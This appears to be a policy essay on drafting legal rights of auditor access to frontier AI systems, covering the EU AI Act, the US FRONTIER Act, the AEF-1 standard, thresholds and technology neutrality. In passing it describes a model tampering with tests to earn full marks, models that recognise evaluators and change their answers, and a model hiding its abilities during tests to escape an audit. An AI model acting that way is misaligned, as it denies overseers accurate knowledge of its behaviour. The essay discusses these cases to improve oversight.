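The code shows how the developer made the model. For instance, training code may give a programming model full marks whenever its program passes a set of tests. An auditor who reads this code can see that the model could also earn full marks by tampering with the tests, and can then check whether it does.

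### The same words in 2026

Negotiators settled the AI Act's wording before models that reason in writing became common. A model produces this reasoning only when it runs, so a right to the source code doesn't cover it. A right to the model's "outputs" might not cover it either, if the company shows users only a summary.

Source code is more useful for auditing agents, because the program that connects a model to its tools is ordinary software that determines, for example, which commands the agent can run without a person's approval. But an auditor also needs the agent's logs to follow the whole chain of actions it took.

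Safety filters are often trained models themselves, so the code shows when the system calls the filter but not which requests the filter blocks. A clause that grants access to "the model" may leave out the filter.

Brundage and colleagues warn that frequent updates can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want each finding to apply only to the version the auditor tested, with a reassessment after an update. An auditor who can use a right of access only once a year will miss most versions, whatever material the right covers.

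If a rule's duties begin when a product goes on sale, the rule can also miss the period when a company uses the model only internally. The FRONTIER Act bill avoids this gap by applying its section 5 duties, including access for independent verification organizations (IVOs), to risks from internal use.

Access rules are hardest to draft for models that recognise their testers. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,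 says newer ones no longer do.

Anonymous accounts might help, but a list of technical materials is unlikely to include them, because they are a condition of access rather than part of the system.

### Functional wording

A functional rule, such as one that grants "reasonably necessary" access, could cover hidden reasoning, a safety filter or an anonymous account without naming any of them. Lawmakers wouldn't need to amend the rule to include them, as long as the auditor can explain why the access is necessary for the audit.

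However, the auditor and the developer may have to argue in every audit about what access is necessary, and delay usually helps the developer. If an auditor needs three months to win a request for anonymous accounts and the developer updates its model every month, the product will have changed three times by the time the auditor gets access.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for such disputes. Before testing, the auditor writes a plan that states the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must propose an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator decides. If evidence is still missing, the auditor can report "insufficient evidence", so a company gains less by withholding it. The procedure would make vague wording easier to apply, but only if the oversight body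 has technical staff and the arbitrator decides quickly.

### Open-ended lists

An open-ended list gives examples and leaves room for others. It settles whether the items it names are covered. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the list in the EU's draft regulation partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers.

The examples can also narrow the rule. Courts often interpret general words in light of the specific ones next to them, a principle lawyers call *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). A developer could cite it to limit "materials" in the Illinois audit law to documents. The EU regulation's list is harder to narrow this way because its examples range from weights to the computers that run the model.

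### Yardsticks that move with company practice

The EU refers to employee-level access and, in the code of practice, to the "state of the art". The meaning of both terms changes as companies change what they do, which can happen within weeks. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an August report by Anthropic. The reviewers had only the company's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators.

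METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed just over two weeks later, and METR had much deeper access for it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A standard based on the best current practice would have quickly come to require that evaluators see more, but it would have done little to expand what they could publish.

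Companies can lower such a standard as well as raise it. A standard based on employees' access could also become outdated as AI agents take over more research. If a company let its agents read a model's activations but gave its staff only summaries, "the access that employees have" might not include the activations.

### Delegation to a regulator

A regulator can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can, and it learns from dealing with several companies. But it may also use this power in secret. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She considers security reviews before release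 reasonable, but wants published thresholds and time limits. Without these, developers don't know what they must provide, and outsiders can't judge whether officials are asking for the right access.

American regulators also now have less freedom to interpret old wording as covering new technology. In 2006, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to extend the wiretap law CALEA to broadband, applying a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. A legislature can still expressly authorise an agency to set the details, as New York's bill does for "the level of access". An agency would have much less support for demanding weights under a statute that grants access only to "source code".

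### AEF-1 and references to outside standards

A law can also refer to a standard that another body maintains. One candidate is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering technical access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. It also includes a checklist that evaluators can use to report whether they met the conditions.

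The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". It gives AEF-1 as an example and links to early uses by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The letter asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, which is more than AEF-1 asks for.

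AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 doesn't specify when each method of access is necessary. If the Illinois law referred to AEF-1, the word "technical" would help an auditor who wanted to query the model and not just read about it. But the auditor and the audited company would then argue about what access is "sufficient" instead of what is "reasonably necessary".

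The rules on independence are more concrete, but critics have already found gaps in them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs or job offers. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about current employment was, correctly, "No". The process section of METR's report disclosed the talks, but a reader who relied on the checklist answer would have missed them. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

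A law that refers to a fixed version of AEF-1 would keep this gap even if the forum later closed it. A law that refers to whichever version is current would include the correction, but also any later change that weakened the standard. The forum's chair works for Transluce, whose evaluations follow AEF-1, so the forum is partly writing rules for its own members. As a compromise, American health-records rules require a federal office to approve each new version of the FHIR standard before companies may use it.

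### Legal limits on private rule-making

American constitutional law makes references to future versions risky. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised law that let producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a federal commission.

In 2020, Congress raised the same issue when it let a private authority write national rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission could reject those rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held this unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the commission change the rules itself. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company prepares the figures, because the FCC makes the final decision.

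A legislature that copied the current version of AEF-1 into a law would itself be deciding what the law requires. If the law instead adopted future versions automatically, a developer could argue that the forum was making law. Some state courts have rejected references to future editions of private codes for this reason.

A law can also refer to standards without naming the organisation that writes them, as Illinois does by requiring auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". If enough auditors adopted AEF-1, they could cite it as evidence of accepted practice, and a court could decide how much weight to give it. This would avoid giving power to the forum, but nobody would know in advance which parts of AEF-1 were binding.

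The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that an institution couldn't delegate broad discretion to private bodies. Under the AI Act, standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request, and companies can use them to show that they comply with the Act. A standard has this legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to it.

Two proposals would keep public control over frequently updated standards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval. They model it on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, which needs the SEC's approval for its rules. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a standing group that would regularly update the standards for evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act and vet outside evaluators. Both would take time to set up,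 and approval would slow each update.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Numerical thresholds often determine whether a company needs an auditor. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Two further thresholds, one for revenue and one for spending, determine which audits a developer needs. Both cover the previous three years, and a developer must meet both.

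| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, plus IVO assessment at least every six months |

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these numbers but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

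The bill also requires the official to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency could require a lower threshold, but the bill doesn't allow the official to lower it. If the computing power needed for a dangerous hacking ability halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2027 would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 2028 and 0.75 × 10²⁶ in 2029. The 2029 model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the law.

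The restriction protects smaller companies because only Congress could extend the law to them. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants the computing threshold to be adjustable up or down. King would also cover any model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce, and any developer that meets either the revenue or the spending test. If developers had to meet both tests, a start-up could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still avoid an IVO.

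A benchmark measures danger more directly than computing power does, but a model that hides its abilities during tests could score below the threshold. Its developer would then avoid the audit that might have detected the deception. Using several triggers, as King suggests, makes this less likely.

De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent for public thresholds. For decades, the US has published limits such as the length of encryption keys or the speed of processors, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Updating such rules can require more than adjusting a number. In 2006, the government replaced its measure of computer performance.

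### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date makes someone reconsider a rule, but it doesn't ensure a change. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the rules on developers' safety frameworks every year. Neither this review nor the review of thresholds could change the Act's access clause, which only Congress could amend.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the state revoke a licence for the same reason, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Such a provision gives auditors a strong reason to keep their methods current, but it may also discourage candour, because an auditor that admits its methods no longer work on the newest models could lose its business.

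An expiry clause puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule ends unless they renew it. It can also end a rule that nobody considers outdated. A 2015 American law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress did not revive it until November. If an access requirement lapsed in the same way, the developer would again decide what auditors see.

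Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting only the technical list expire. The general right of access would continue, and the regulator would have to renew or replace the list every few years. If the regulator missed the deadline, auditors would lose some certainty but not all access.

### The dispute over technology neutrality

An older dispute about whether laws should be technology-neutral underlies these drafting choices. In the 2006 essay *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Bert-Jaap Koops showed that people use the term for several aims. Some want the law to treat equivalent activities alike, online and offline. Others want it to avoid favouring one technology over another, or to last longer without amendment. The third aim conflicts with legal certainty, because the more abstract a rule is, the harder it is for people to know what it requires.

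Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes three forms of neutrality. A technology-indifferent law applies in the same way whatever technology people use. An implementation-neutral law concerns a particular technology but doesn't favour one version of it. A potentially neutral law seems to favour one version, though others could be adapted to comply. A rule requiring "all information reasonably necessary" is technology-indifferent. A rule requiring "access through an API" is implementation-neutral, because it leaves the design of the API open. A rule requiring answers "in the format of the current API" would be at most potentially neutral. A developer could therefore call an API rule neutral even though it excludes an auditor who needs to work on the company's premises.

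In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses identified four legal problems that follow technical change, and neutral wording doesn't solve all of them. Each has a counterpart in AI audits:

- A new activity may need a new rule, as when companies began to rely on powerful models internally before release.
- People may be unsure how an old rule applies, for example whether hidden reasoning counts as an "output".
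- A rule may cover too much or too little. "Source code" includes a program that formats logs but leaves out the weights.
- A rule may become obsolete, as a duty to provide a particular API would if auditors stopped using it.

Functional wording helps most with the third and fourth problems, but it can make the second worse. It also can't create a duty that lawmakers never considered.

Paul Ohm argued for rules that name specific technologies in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral surveillance law automatically extends police powers to each new technology, even if it reveals far more about people than the old one did. A law that names a technology covers only that technology, so the police have to return to Congress, which can then weigh privacy against security again. For instance, American law defined a "pen register" as a device that records the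 numbers dialled on a telephone line until 2001, when Congress broadened the definition to also cover the addressing information of internet communications.

Ohm's argument applies most directly to regulators' powers. Elected lawmakers didn't vote on the Commission's list, which goes well beyond the APIs and source code that the AI Act names. CCIA Europe's complaint that the Commission was creating new powers resembles Ohm's concern, although the information belongs to large companies rather than private individuals. An auditor who reads customers' conversations raises the concern more directly, so lawmakers have a good reason to write specific limits on such access.

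The argument is weaker for the rest of an audit, because an outdated access requirement lets the developer keep secrets, whereas an outdated surveillance power protects the people it targets. The police also have a strong reason to ask for a new law when their powers fall behind technology. Auditors are fewer, have less influence over legislators, and may depend on the developer for work, so an outdated access requirement could remain in force for years.

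### What auditors said about keeping pace

Auditors and researchers in 2026 mostly described problems that better drafting alone can't fix. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they expand from one model to a whole system and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. An auditor can therefore get more access and still be less certain about the result.

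Researchers also disagree about how to audit models that recognise tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to detect them. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't help auditors anticipate problems. Legislators who required either method would be taking sides in an unsettled debate.

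Standards bodies have responded by staying general. NIST plans to leave specific methods out of its draft for a standard on AI testing because the technology and the methods are changing so quickly. Such a standard will take longer to become outdated, but a court can't use it to determine which access an auditor needs. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, and UK AISI reports that members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents.

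Chiodo's main concern was staff. He said that auditors can't get anything done with a million documents and nobody to explain them, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A right to interview employees may therefore stay useful longer than any list of technical items, since employees can explain new tools the law's drafters had never heard of.
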